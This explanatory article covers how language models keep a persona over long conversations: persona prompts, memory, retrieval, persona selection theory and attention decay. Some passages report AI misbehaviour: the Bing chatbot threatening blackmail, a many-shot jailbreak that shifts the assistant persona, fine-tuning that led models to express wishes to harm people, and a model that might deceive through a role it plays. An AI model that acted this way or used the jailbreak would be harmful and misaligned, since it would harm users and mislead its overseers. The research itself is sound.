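# How language models keep a persona over long conversations

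## What a persona is and how a language model produces one

In the study of language models, a persona is a recognisable set of facts, traits, views and speech habits that a model's replies express. It may be an invented character in a game, a simulation of a real person, or the polite AI assistant that answers by default. Tutoring programs, companion apps and simulated survey panels all depend on the persona staying the same from the first message to the hundredth, but it often changes.

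In the 2010s, researchers began to describe a chatbot's persona in a handful of written sentences. Chatbots of that decade learned from film subtitles and Twitter threads, which mix thousands of speakers, and ended up talking like an average of all of them. A 2016 remedy gave every Twitter user a learned vector. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) preferred plain text that anyone could read and edit. They paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences each, and showed them a sample about a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. They then paired workers at random, gave each a profile, and asked the two to get to know each other. The dataset, PersonaChat, holds 162,064 messages in 10,907 conversations. The conversations averaged only about fifteen messages each, so researchers had little reason to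 ask how a persona lasts. A second group of workers rewrote the profiles so that a system could not succeed by matching words. For example, "I like basketball" became an admiration for Michael Jordan. Some of the models took the profile as text placed before the conversation, and it improved their predictions of what the speaker would say next.

According to *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), later work moved on to literary and historical figures. A list of facts is a thin description of such figures. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more carefully as whatever stays constant across one speaker's texts, such that persona and situation together predict behaviour. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because they behave the same way when the same situation recurs. In a long conversation, then, a character can turn solemn when the subject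 changes to a funeral without drifting. It has drifted if it answers the same question in the same circumstances with different values.

### Tokens, layers and the context window

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens before it. This probability is written P(w_(n+1) | w_1 … w_n). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. From the second token of a reply onwards, the text therefore includes the model's own output.

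The model is a neural network made of stacked layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer transforms it. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information from earlier positions into each position, in proportions that the network computes from their content, so a word in a character description can influence a reply thousands of tokens later. The numbers that control these transformations are called weights. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed while the model generates text.

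A language model can use only a limited amount of text for each reply, and this limit is called the context window. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has a window of 128,000 tokens, counting both input and output. Windows have since grown, reaching a million tokens in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). Anything outside the window can influence the reply only if it has left a trace in the model's weights.

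Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever document it receives. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the input looks like a dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2021 system that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Post-training then adjusts the weights on such dialogues, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely, until the model acts as a helpful assistant without the samples. The character that a chat model shows when no one assigns it another role is called the default assistant persona. A chat model can still continue text as a base model does. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6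 a request for a poem about cats without the markers that normally delimit a chat, the model treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and wrote out the rest of the file's metadata.

### How the persona comes back at each reply

An ordinary chat model retains nothing of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer's software normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message. OpenAI describes its text generation in the same terms. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers, but this only saves the developer from resending it, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a stored chain as input to each new reply. The model therefore produces the persona afresh for each reply, from its weights and the text it receives.

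Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, put this into a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

r_t = f(p, h_(t−1), u_t)

Here r_t is the model's reply in round t, where a round is one message from each side. The persona prompt p is usually part of the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, tells the model how to behave, and is mostly hidden from the user. The history h_(t−1) contains all earlier messages from both sides, and u_t is the user's new message. The function f is the model with its weights. If p is empty and the history is neutral, the model replies as its default assistant persona.

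Suppose p describes Oskar, a retired ferry mechanic from Bergen who dislikes small talk. In round 1, the user asks how the winter was. There is no history yet, so the model computes r_1 from p and the question alone. Oskar replies that it was long and that his dog, Pelle, slept by the stove through most of it. Nothing in p mentions a dog, so Pelle exists only in the history. In round 2, the user asks how old the dog is, and the model computes r_2 from p, the first exchange and the new question. If r_1 were deleted, the same model with the same prompt might give Oskar a dog called Bamse, or no dog. If p were deleted instead, the model would still have one dry sentence to continue from, but no information about ferries or Bergen. A developer can also write r_1 themselves, since Anthropic's interface accepts earlier assistant messages that the model never wrote. An effusive r_1 in Oskar's name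 would make an effusive r_2 more likely.

A text prompt is one of four ways to give the model the Oskar persona. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards, would change the weights so that f produces Oskar even when p is empty. Learned vectors can be used in place of words at the start of the input. A program can also add a vector to the activations in the middle of the network while the model writes. A prompt is easy to change, but it shares the context window with all the other text in the conversation. Fine-tuned weights persist across conversations, but they change the model for everyone who uses that copy.

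### Three kinds of feedback

Feedback affects a persona through at least three loops, which act on very different timescales and are easily confused. In the most basic loop, the one that produced Pelle, each reply joins the history and shapes the replies after it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of this loop on tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarising. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced all of the model's replies except the last with the single word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding the placeholder to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the content of the old replies had lowered the scores, not their length. The researchers then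 replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports similar evidence from repeated questions. Llama 3.1 answered a fair share of them differently depending on the surrounding conversation, and the effect was larger when the conversation kept to one topic. The loop may matter less than one would think for everyday requests. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models often did about as well with much of the history removed. A task can survive this because the new message often contains all the instructions the model needs. Removing history is riskier for a character, because part of what defines him may exist only in his earlier replies.

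In a correction loop, a person or a second program checks the replies during the conversation and inserts a reminder into the context when the character slips. Anthropic's interface supports this on its recent models by letting a developer add a system message partway through, with the same authority as the opening one. The reminder changes the model's context but not its weights, so its effect lasts at most until the conversation ends.

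Training is a much slower feedback loop. People or other models rate replies, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that replies like the highly rated ones become more probable in all later conversations. A user who tells Oskar to stop being so cheerful does not change the weights unless the developer later trains the model on that conversation.

### The role-play account and the persona selection model

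*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers an explanation of why a model that predicts text produces characters, and much later work builds on it. When a base model is given a description of one participant and some sample dialogue before a conversation, the most plausible continuation is whatever a person of that description would say next, because stories, interviews and scripts in the training text usually go on that way. The description is short, however, and as the conversation grows, new text extends or overwrites the original characterisation. A user can therefore lead the model into a quite different part, with or without meaning to. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for one of them. On the role-play account, the conversations had supplied the opening of a familiar kind of story,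 and the model continued it.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as maintaining a range of characters that fit the text so far, which each new sentence narrows, whereas an actor settles on a part beforehand. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When asked to think of an object, the model doesn't pick one and only keeps its answers consistent with each other. If you regenerate the final reply, in which it reveals the object, it will sometimes name a different one that fits equally well. Oskar's dog is likewise undetermined until someone mentions it. Shanahan and colleagues point out an easy remedy, which is to have the model write down its choice in a note that the user does not see.

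Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and said so. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to chat models. Pretraining, on their view, teaches a network to simulate a great many personas: real people, fictional characters, other AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Formally, *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example pairs an input x with a reply y, the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted y gain probability and the others lose it. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

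P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

As an invented example, a model might start with a 95% probability that the Assistant is competent and honest and a 5% probability that it is malicious, where the honest character would write insecure code unprompted 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. A single example of insecure code would then raise the probability of the malicious Assistant to about 72%. Real training moves in far smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think that strictly equating fine-tuning with conditioning goes too far. Still, experiments have found a surprising shift in the same direction. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests later expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, as it should if the code no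 longer reveals anything about the character who wrote it.

Post-training makes the Assistant the default persona but leaves the others in the weights, where a prompt can bring them out. Newer experiments are also consistent with this. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training on stories about human characters passed their traits on to the Assistant, including a habit of talking about crows. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tried to delete an impolite persona from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One standard method cut the model's ability to reproduce its old rude answers to about a fifth, but a score for how much of the rudeness itself had been removed rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. The model had lost particular answers but kept the tendency to write new rude ones.

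Marks and colleagues argue that training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single fixed character, and that the conversation narrows this distribution further, in whatever direction the text points. In one well-known attack, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They explain that these examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything. The persona can therefore drift from its default over a long conversation without any change in the weights. The Assistant is still more stable than most characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls it a privileged persona, unlike the fleeting characters of the earlier simulator view. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that chat models can recognise when they are generating the text themselves, while base models cannot.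 Some of the structure predates post-training, since base models already have the Assistant Axis, a direction in the activations associated with assistant-like characters.

Marks and colleagues consider the main open question about their theory to be how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of positions. At one end, the network has no goals of its own, and any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has its own goals and is only playing the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that the network learns a simple mechanism in post-training for choosing between characters. For example, a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a liar. It could also learn to answer every question about those games as a character whose knowledge stops in 2020, in which case the system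 would deceive even though none of its characters lied.

One experiment counts against the strictest version of the view that the model is a neutral engine. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads would lead to a task the Assistant likes, and tails to one it dislikes. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the chat model favoured the outcome the Assistant prefers, while its base model stayed near an even split. The Assistant's preferences had influenced text written as the user. Marks and colleagues list several explanations and do not think the evidence is enough to choose between them.

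There are other reasons to be cautious about persona theory. When Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to portray a coherent character and failing. They may be right, but a theory that can explain strange behaviour as a failed portrayal is hard to refute. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites the argument that post-training leaves the assistant an underspecified fictional character, whose gaps the model fills with patterns from its training text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay, calls persona theory an incomplete model of AI behaviour, both now and in future. Marks and colleagues also expect that much heavier post-training could give models goals that belong to no persona. The study of long conversations needs only the weaker claim that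 weights and context together determine which character is likely to speak next, and the evidence for that is good.

### How researchers check who is answering

Researchers can test whether a persona has lasted by asking the model test questions, called probe questions, at chosen points in a conversation and having the answers marked to see which persona gave them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds with characters such as HAL 9000, then asked the same probe questions at ten evenly spaced points in each dialogue, starting from an empty history. They left the answers out of the dialogue so that one test could not affect the next. They also asked the model the same questions without a persona, which makes it possible to tell whether a character is merely getting worse or is fading into the default assistant.

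Thousands of answers are too many for people to mark, so most studies use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. The judge in *Persistent Personas?* rated each reply in the dialogues from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. To check the judge, one of the researchers marked 250 items by hand, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but small differences between models could still be noise from the judge. A careless scoring scheme can also give a high score to a broken model. In the unlearning experiments of Li and colleagues, one method scored 73.7 out of 100 for removing the rude persona, and only a separate quality score of 1.1 out of 100 showed that the model had stopped producing usable answers.

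Role-play benchmarks have another weakness, according to *AgentPersonaBench*, because most of them test whether a text sounds like the character. A judge using that test would pass a gruff, convincing Oskar even if his dog's name had changed since round 1, unless a probe question was about the dog.

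## Personas written into the context: system prompts, profiles and memory

A one-sentence prompt like Oskar's leaves the model to make up nearly everything else about him, including the dog. Character platforms therefore ask creators for a longer profile, usually through a form with separate fields. Convai's *Character Description*, a guide for developers who build talking characters into their own applications, allows 1,000 words for story, traits and behavioural guidelines, and has a separate field for speaking style and sample lines. A fuller profile for Oskar might look like this:

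| Part | Oskar's profile | What it changes in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 71, retired ferry mechanic, lives alone in Bergen | Answers about his life agree with each other |
| Traits | Dry; patient with engines, impatient with chatter | Which subjects he warms to and which he cuts short |
| Speech style | Short sentences, exact names for engine parts | Length and vocabulary of every reply |
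| Relations | His daughter Ingrid rings on Sundays | Tone when a particular person comes up |
| Sample dialogue | On retirement: "The boats still leave on time. Nobody rings me about it." | Rhythm and humour, which are hard to describe |
| Scene | A café by the quay in November; the user is a stranger | Where the talk starts and what he can see |
| Limits | Knows nothing of events after 2019 | Whether he admits ignorance or answers like an assistant |

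Of these parts, the description affects the replies most, according to the creators' guide of Storychat, a character-chat platform. The character's opening message also has a large effect, and it sets the voice because it is the first entry in the history. The public biography has no effect because it never reaches the model. SillyTavern's *Prompts*, the manual of a program that hobbyists use for role-play, adds that showing a manner of speech is often easier than explaining it, and that models follow instructions about what to do more readily than prohibitions. The advice in both guides comes from people who run many characters and is not based on experiments.

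### How a platform assembles the prompt

Before every reply, software joins these parts into a single text. Character.AI, a large platform for user-made characters, has published the tool it built for this, *Prompt Poet*. The example template in its documentation lays out the prompt like a play script. The script opens with the date and a line under the character's name that contains its title and description. A narrator's lines then give the longer definition, and a line under the user's name describes the user. Any messages the user has pinned come next, followed by the recent messages in order. The prompt ends with the character's name and a colon, so the most likely continuation is that character's next line.

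The template also determines what is cut when the text gets too long. Each part can have a truncation priority, and a part without one always stays. In the documentation's example, a limit of 80 tokens removes the opening greetings but keeps the instructions and a later request for help with homework. The tool deliberately cuts more than it has to, so a character loses earlier messages in blocks. This keeps the start of the prompt the same for several messages, and the servers can reuse their earlier computations for it.

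Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained* describes a different rule for sample dialogue on Chai, another platform. The software removes the sample conversation from the top as the real one grows, and once it is gone, the character's own earlier replies are the only samples left. The default window is only 512 tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The persona always stays in the window but may fill at most half of it, and the software cuts any excess from the end, so a creator who leaves the most important trait until last may lose it without noticing.

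This is also why changing the prompt late in a conversation often has less effect than users hope. According to SillyTavern's manual, the model treats the message history as a style guide, as if all of it had followed the current instructions. If Oskar has been chatty for fifty rounds, the history contains fifty counterexamples to a new line asking for short sentences. The manual advises users to correct or regenerate a bad reply at once, before the model builds on it.

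The speaker labels on earlier messages also affect how well a model keeps its persona. When two models talk to each other, each one's reply is the other's incoming message, and a carelessly joined transcript can make them mix up who said what. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) stored neutral speaker names and relabelled the transcript for each model, so that its own messages came under "self" and the other's under "partner". They compared this with an ordinary transcript using 50 personas, each in three conversations of up to 20 messages. Relabelling reduced drift in all three models tested. The largest effect, three-quarters of a standard deviation, was on GPT-4o-mini's answers about the character's emotions. Relabelling also stopped one speaker from gradually mirroring the other.

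### Which details help

Few experiments test the fields of a profile separately. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come close in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, where they compare their own method with three kinds of prompt as baselines: a single adjective, a full profile, and a set of examples. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on CharacterEval, a collection of 1,785 dialogues with 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. A scoring model trained for role-play rated the replies, and higher scores are better in every column.

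| Prompt | Speech in character (Qwen) | Speech in character (Llama) | Avoiding false knowledge (Qwen) | Avoiding false knowledge (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective | 2.38 | 2.08 | 3.23 | 2.98 |
| Full profile | 2.94 | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.44 |
| Examples | 2.42 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

The full profile made both models sound more like the character, but they also made more mistakes, probably because a character with more to say about itself makes more claims that can be false. Examples improved Llama's speech a great deal and Qwen's hardly at all, so advice about sample dialogue may not carry over from one model to another.

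The format of a profile matters too. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared three profile formats for the same characters, taken from ten English and six Chinese novels. The first was a plain narrative of the character's life. The second was a profile card, which reduced Tom Sawyer's core traits to adjectives such as "mischievous" and "clever". The third explained each trait in a sentence and described how the character behaves in recurring situations, with phrases that might signal each situation and the period of life it belongs to. It also came with instructions for using the profile. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on eight measures. Across seven small open models, the narrative averaged 7.54, the card 7.56 and the third format 7.82.

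On English dialogues, all seven models were worse with the card than with the narrative at showing the side of the character that suited the scene, which the card's overall score doesn't show. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 7.97 with the narrative to 6.72 with the card. An adjective such as "mischievous" leaves out the circumstances in which Tom behaves that way, which a story preserves. The third format recovered much of this loss, although in English it beat the plain narrative on this measure in only four of the seven models.

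### When the conversation outgrows the window

Storychat gives free users 8,000 tokens of context and its top subscribers 64,000. Anyone who raises the limit towards a million uses up their allowance faster. The model therefore receives only part of most long conversations, even when the whole conversation would fit in its context window.

The simplest response is truncation, in which the oldest messages disappear. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, the guide to a text adventure game, admits what this does to a story: if the model forgets the player's choices after a few thousand tokens, the choices become meaningless. The game therefore combines automatic summaries with a bank of stored memories, and most platforms now do something similar. The formula for a reply then gains two terms:

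r_t = f(p, s, m_t, h_recent, u_t)

Here p is still the profile and u_t the new message. The recent part of the history is h_recent, the summary s replaces the older part, and m_t is whatever the software has retrieved from storage for this reply.

To produce the summary s, the software asks a model to summarize the oldest messages. When more messages age out, it usually asks the model for a new summary based on the old one and the new material. Each later summary is therefore partly a summary of a summary. If one version leaves out Oskar's dog, no later version can restore it unless the dog comes up again. Pinned text avoids this because it stays word for word. Character.AI added more tools of this kind in May 2026. *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny* (Kim, 2026) reports that users can pin key messages and edit a list of facts that the system collects about the characters.

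### One retrieval step

Retrieval keeps details outside the prompt and adds them only when they seem relevant. In the simplest version, a lorebook, each entry has content and a few trigger words. When a trigger word appears in the conversation, the software adds the entry to the context. Storychat allows five entries per character on its free plan and up to a hundred on its more expensive ones.

Suppose that in round 200 the user asks Oskar, "Is he still sleeping by the stove?" Round 1, where Oskar mentioned Pelle, left the window long ago. A lorebook entry with the triggers "Pelle" and "dog" stays where it is, because neither word appears. A search by meaning can still find it. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, converts the question into a vector q. Each stored memory already has a vector d. The program computes the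 cosine of the angle between them,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

and ranks the memories. In this invented case, "Oskar's dog, Pelle, sleeps by the stove" scores 0.78, "Oskar mended the stove himself" 0.61 and "Oskar worked on the Bergen ferries" 0.22. The program copies the top two into the prompt, ahead of the recent messages, and the model writes: "Moved to the doormat. He likes the draught."

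The reply contains a new fact, so the software has to store it. If the software adds an entry about the doormat without marking the stove entry as out of date, the next search may return both, and the model could use either one as the place where Pelle sleeps.

### Separate stores, and recall before response

A search like this treats all memories alike, which suits facts better than character. For Oskar, it could return the story of a broken engine but nothing about his temper. Several groups now separate different kinds of persona knowledge. *FictionRAG* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate stores for the plot events, character traits and world rules that apply to a character from a novel. Before the model replies, a loop checks the retrieved material for faults, such as a conflict with one of the world's rules, and corrects the retrieval. On twenty classic novels, the system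 beat existing methods on factual accuracy, persona stability and consistency with the fictional world. An open conversation, however, has no fixed plot to check against.

Memory stores can also limit what a character knows. *Staying In Character* (2026) describes characters who state facts that are true in the book but that they could not have learned. The cause may be a memory shared by the whole cast, or the model's training on the novel. The paper's remedy, ReverieMem, has one layer for scenes the character has lived through, another for facts visible only from the character's point of view, and a third for how the character expresses itself in different situations. The third layer is meant to prevent a separate problem, where a character speaks in the same voice whatever the situation.

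Persona documents can also convey much of a character's personality. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) introduced a test set of 450 questions about 15 fictional characters, with persona documents averaging about 65,000 characters of text each. Its retrieval framework reproduced both the characters' knowledge and attributes such as personality.

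Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, suggest that drift may partly be a failure to act on the relevant part of a profile, even when the model still has the whole profile in its prompt. Wang and colleagues address this with prompt instructions that make the model recall before it responds, without any external search. The instructions tell the model to establish who the character is from the core traits, find the situation in the profile that matches the dialogue, and check what the character can know at that point in the story before writing the reply.

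The instructions themselves added little. For Qwen3-4B, the restructured profile alone raised the average score from 7.85 to 7.97, and adding the instructions brought it to 8.07. For another small model, GLM-4-9B, the scores were 7.86, 8.04 and 8.06. Large models gained almost nothing from the profile and instructions together, with Qwen3-Max going from 8.08 to 8.07 and GLM-4.7 from 8.11 to 8.13. Wang and colleagues ran each condition once, so differences this small may be noise. Their results are still good evidence that small models need a well-organised profile. However, they asked for only one reply per dialogue, after excerpts that averaged about eleven messages in English and nine in Chinese, so the results are weak evidence about conversations lasting hundreds of rounds.

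### Persona Dynamic Decoding

Persona Dynamic Decoding, a method by Liu and colleagues, needs no training and works as the model picks each word. It estimates which lines of the profile matter in the current scene and raises the probability of words that fit those lines.

The model first writes a draft reply G from the full prompt T, which contains the profile, the dialogue so far and the new message. The program then deletes one attribute i from the prompt, which gives T_i, and computes how much less likely the same draft has become. The importance of the attribute is

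I_i = log [ P(G | T) / P(G | T_i) ]

Suppose the user asks about the winter and the draft answer is curt. If the draft is 3.3 times as likely with the line about chatter as without it, that line's importance is about 1.2. If Oskar's trade makes the draft only 1.35 times as likely, its importance is 0.3. In one of the experiments, a character's personality and special skills carried the most weight when she bantered about martial arts, while her views on life and education became important when she advised a friend.

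The program keeps the two most important attributes and generates the real reply token by token. For each candidate token y_t it computes a reward r_i, which measures how much attribute i favours that token and the one before it:

r_i = Σ log [ P(y_k | T, y_<k) / P(y_k | T_i, y_<k) ], summed over k = t−1 and k = t

It then combines the rewards, weighted by importance, and adjusts the model's original probabilities:

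R = Σ I_i r_i / √(Σ r_i²)

P_new(y_t) ∝ P(y_t | T, y_<t) × exp(R / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the adjustment and was 1 in the experiments. Suppose the model gives "Wonderful" a probability of 0.4 as Oskar's first word and "Long" 0.2. With rewards of −0.8 and 0.1 for the two attributes, "Wonderful" gets an R of about −1.15, while "Long", with 0.8 and 0.1, gets about 1.23. The adjustment takes "Long" from half as likely as "Wonderful" to more than five times as likely. Dividing by the overall size of the rewards makes R depend only on their proportions, which is meant to keep the more important attribute ahead of the other.

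With GPT-4o as judge on CharacterEval and Qwen writing the replies, the method won 48.7% of comparisons against an ordinary full-profile prompt and lost 38.5%. With Llama, it won 39.1% and lost 31.3%. The average score from the role-play scoring model rose from 2.83 to 2.85 for Qwen and from 2.62 to 2.81 for Llama. On a separate test of the Big Five personality traits, scored from 1 to 5, a plain profile already averaged 4.53 and 4.47 on the two models, and the method reached 4.57 on both. These gains are modest given what the method requires. With two attributes, the model has to make three predictions for every token, and the program needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

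The method is also circular because the importance scores depend on the model's own draft, and this matters in long conversations. Liu and colleagues tested this dependence with deliberately poor drafts and found that, on average, 3.66 of the five most important attributes stayed the same. But those drafts came from a model that was still playing the character. If Oskar has been chatty for a hundred rounds, the draft will probably be chatty too, and deleting the line about chatter may make that draft more likely. The line would then get a low or even negative importance score when he needs it most. None of these experiments tested that case.

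### Where written personas break

No profile covers everything, and an invented detail like Pelle is harmless until a later reply contradicts it. In a December 2025 changelog, the character platform Melting (2025) listed a change to stop characters making up things that their settings did not define. Luo and Laban fill such gaps beforehand when they create simulated clients for advice sessions. A program draws attributes such as age, occupation and emotional state at random, and a model rejects combinations that make no sense, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension. The model then turns each remaining combination into a description and can add missing background. These details are in the profile from the first round, so truncating the history does not remove them.

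Limits on a character's knowledge are harder to write down. Wang and colleagues changed the last message in some dialogues to ask about later events in the story or things outside the character's world. The models scored roughly 8 to 9 out of 10 for not giving answers the character couldn't know, but about 6 to 7 for how they handled the question. A believable character would show puzzlement or make a guess that fits what he knows.

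A profile can also contradict the scene. In Melting's example, a character's settings say that she doesn't know where the gym is. She learned the way during the conversation but kept forgetting it, because the software sent the old line again with every message. Saying when the line applied would help, since "did not know the way when she arrived" stays true after she has learned it. Traits cause a subtler conflict. Oskar is impatient with chatter, but if the stranger in the café has just lost her husband, a decent man would let her talk. Wang and colleagues' format has a field that records how a situation strains the character's core traits.

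Summaries preserve facts better than they preserve a character's way of speaking. An accurate summary of the first hundred rounds might read, "Oskar said the winter was long. He has a dog named Pelle, who has moved to the doormat." This keeps the facts but loses the dry humour, and it replaces a hundred samples of Oskar's speech with two sentences of neutral prose. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It criticises ordinary memory systems for reducing conversations to isolated facts, and stores two linked records of each passage, one of what happened and one of what the character made of it. A search that finds the interpretation also retrieves the facts behind it. For the evening with the widow, the first record might be that she talked for an hour about her husband's boat, and the second that Oskar thought the engine had been badly looked after but, for once,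 didn't say so.

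## Why the system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows

A character can fade even when the whole profile is still in the context window. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known explanation, attention decay, in which the model gives the system prompt a shrinking share of its attention as the conversation grows. Papers on persona drift still cite the idea, although the evidence for it was weaker than its reputation suggests.

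### The self-chat test

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts for which a short program can check whether the model complies, so that the test would need neither human markers nor a judge model. Some prompts give the model a character or a language to speak. Others fix the format of its answers, tell it how to answer multiple-choice questions or give it facts to remember. Each prompt has a probe question and a scoring function that returns a number from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe question is what the model does in London as a tourist, and the score is the probability that a language detector assigns to French. For a prompt telling the model to be constantly joyful, the probe is harder. The model is asked about its most disappointing experience, and a program measures how positive the answer sounds.

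Two copies of the same model then talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy plays the user and opens with a stock question, such as one about celebrity culture. Afterwards, the researchers go back to each round, replace the user's message with the probe question and score the new answer.

The researchers ran 200 such conversations with random pairs of prompts on LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The model followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also gradually adopted its partner's prompt, which the researchers measured by asking it the partner's probe questions. For example, a model told to speak French would speak less French and become more joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently but still lost about 10% of its score.

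Scoring by code makes the test easy to run and repeat, but it limits what the test can measure. A program can detect whether a reply is in French, but it would have trouble judging Oskar's dry humour. These results are therefore mainly about simple instructions and apply to whole personas only by extension.

### How Li and colleagues measured attention

Each layer of the network contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. When the model writes token t, a head compares a query vector q_t for the current position with a key vector k_j for every position j so far. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

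α_(t,j) = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The share of attention on the system prompt is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

π(t) = Σ α_(t,j), summed over the tokens j of the system prompt

If all tokens got equal weight, π(t) would be the length of the prompt divided by t. A 100-token prompt would have a share of 10% at token 1,000 and 7.7% at token 1,300, and its share would fall smoothly whoever was speaking. Li and colleagues tracked π(t) through 12 conversations and found that it instead stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and was sharply lower when the model began the next one. Something about the user's messages besides their length seemed to lower the prompt's share.

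They also compared a model before and after training on human feedback. The trained version gave the system prompt a larger share, but the share still fell from round to round.

### The cone argument

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for this staircase. Earlier research had found that the token vectors inside a network point in a narrow range of directions. Li and colleagues treat this range as a convex cone, a region that you can't leave by stretching the vectors inside it or adding them together.

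An attention head does little more than multiply the earlier vectors by a matrix and add them up with positive weights. If the vectors of the system prompt lie in a cone and the matrices keep vectors inside it, the head's output lies in the cone too. The next token comes from that output, so its vector also lies in the cone, and the same is true of each later token in the reply. The model's own text therefore stays close to the directions of the system prompt, which would explain the flat stretches.

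A user's message can introduce a new subject or even a new language, and its vectors may point outside the cone. The smallest cone that contains the whole conversation then gets bigger, and the system prompt's original cone takes up a smaller fraction of it. Li and colleagues show that this fraction is at most roughly proportional to

ε^(d₂ − d₁)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions the cone spans before and after the user's text, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, is how far vectors may stray from those dimensions. With ε = 0.1, three new dimensions reduce the bound by a factor of 1,000.

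The proof requires a much simplified network that leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer and the normalisation steps. It also assumes that the vector of each new token is exactly the direction of the network's final output. One result also treats the user's words as random directions, in which case the cone almost certainly fills the whole space after about 4D tokens, where D is the number of entries in each vector. For the 70B model, D is 8,192, so this would take about 33,000 tokens of user text, eight times the context window of a LLaMA2 model.

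The argument has a more basic gap, because it describes the directions vectors can take but doesn't calculate any attention weights. Li and colleagues treat the shrinking fraction as similar to π(t) but do not derive one from the other. The cone is a reasonable picture of why a user's message might matter more than the model's own words, but it doesn't predict how far the share will fall.

### Split-softmax, repetition and guidance

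If the system prompt gets too little attention, a program can give it more. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, does this inside every attention head while the model writes, without any training. It replaces the share π with π^k, where k is a constant between 0 and 1:

α′_j = (π^k / π) × α_j for tokens of the system prompt

α′_j = ((1 − π^k) / (1 − π)) × α_j for all other tokens

If π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is the square root of 0.04, which is 0.20. The program multiplies the weight of each prompt token by 0.20/0.04 = 5 and every other weight by 0.80/0.96, or about 0.83, so the weights still add up to 1. The relative proportions among prompt tokens stay the same, as do those among conversation tokens. With k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values of k make the intervention stronger. The boost also grows as the share shrinks, so at π = 0.01 the same k multiplies the prompt's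 weights by 10.

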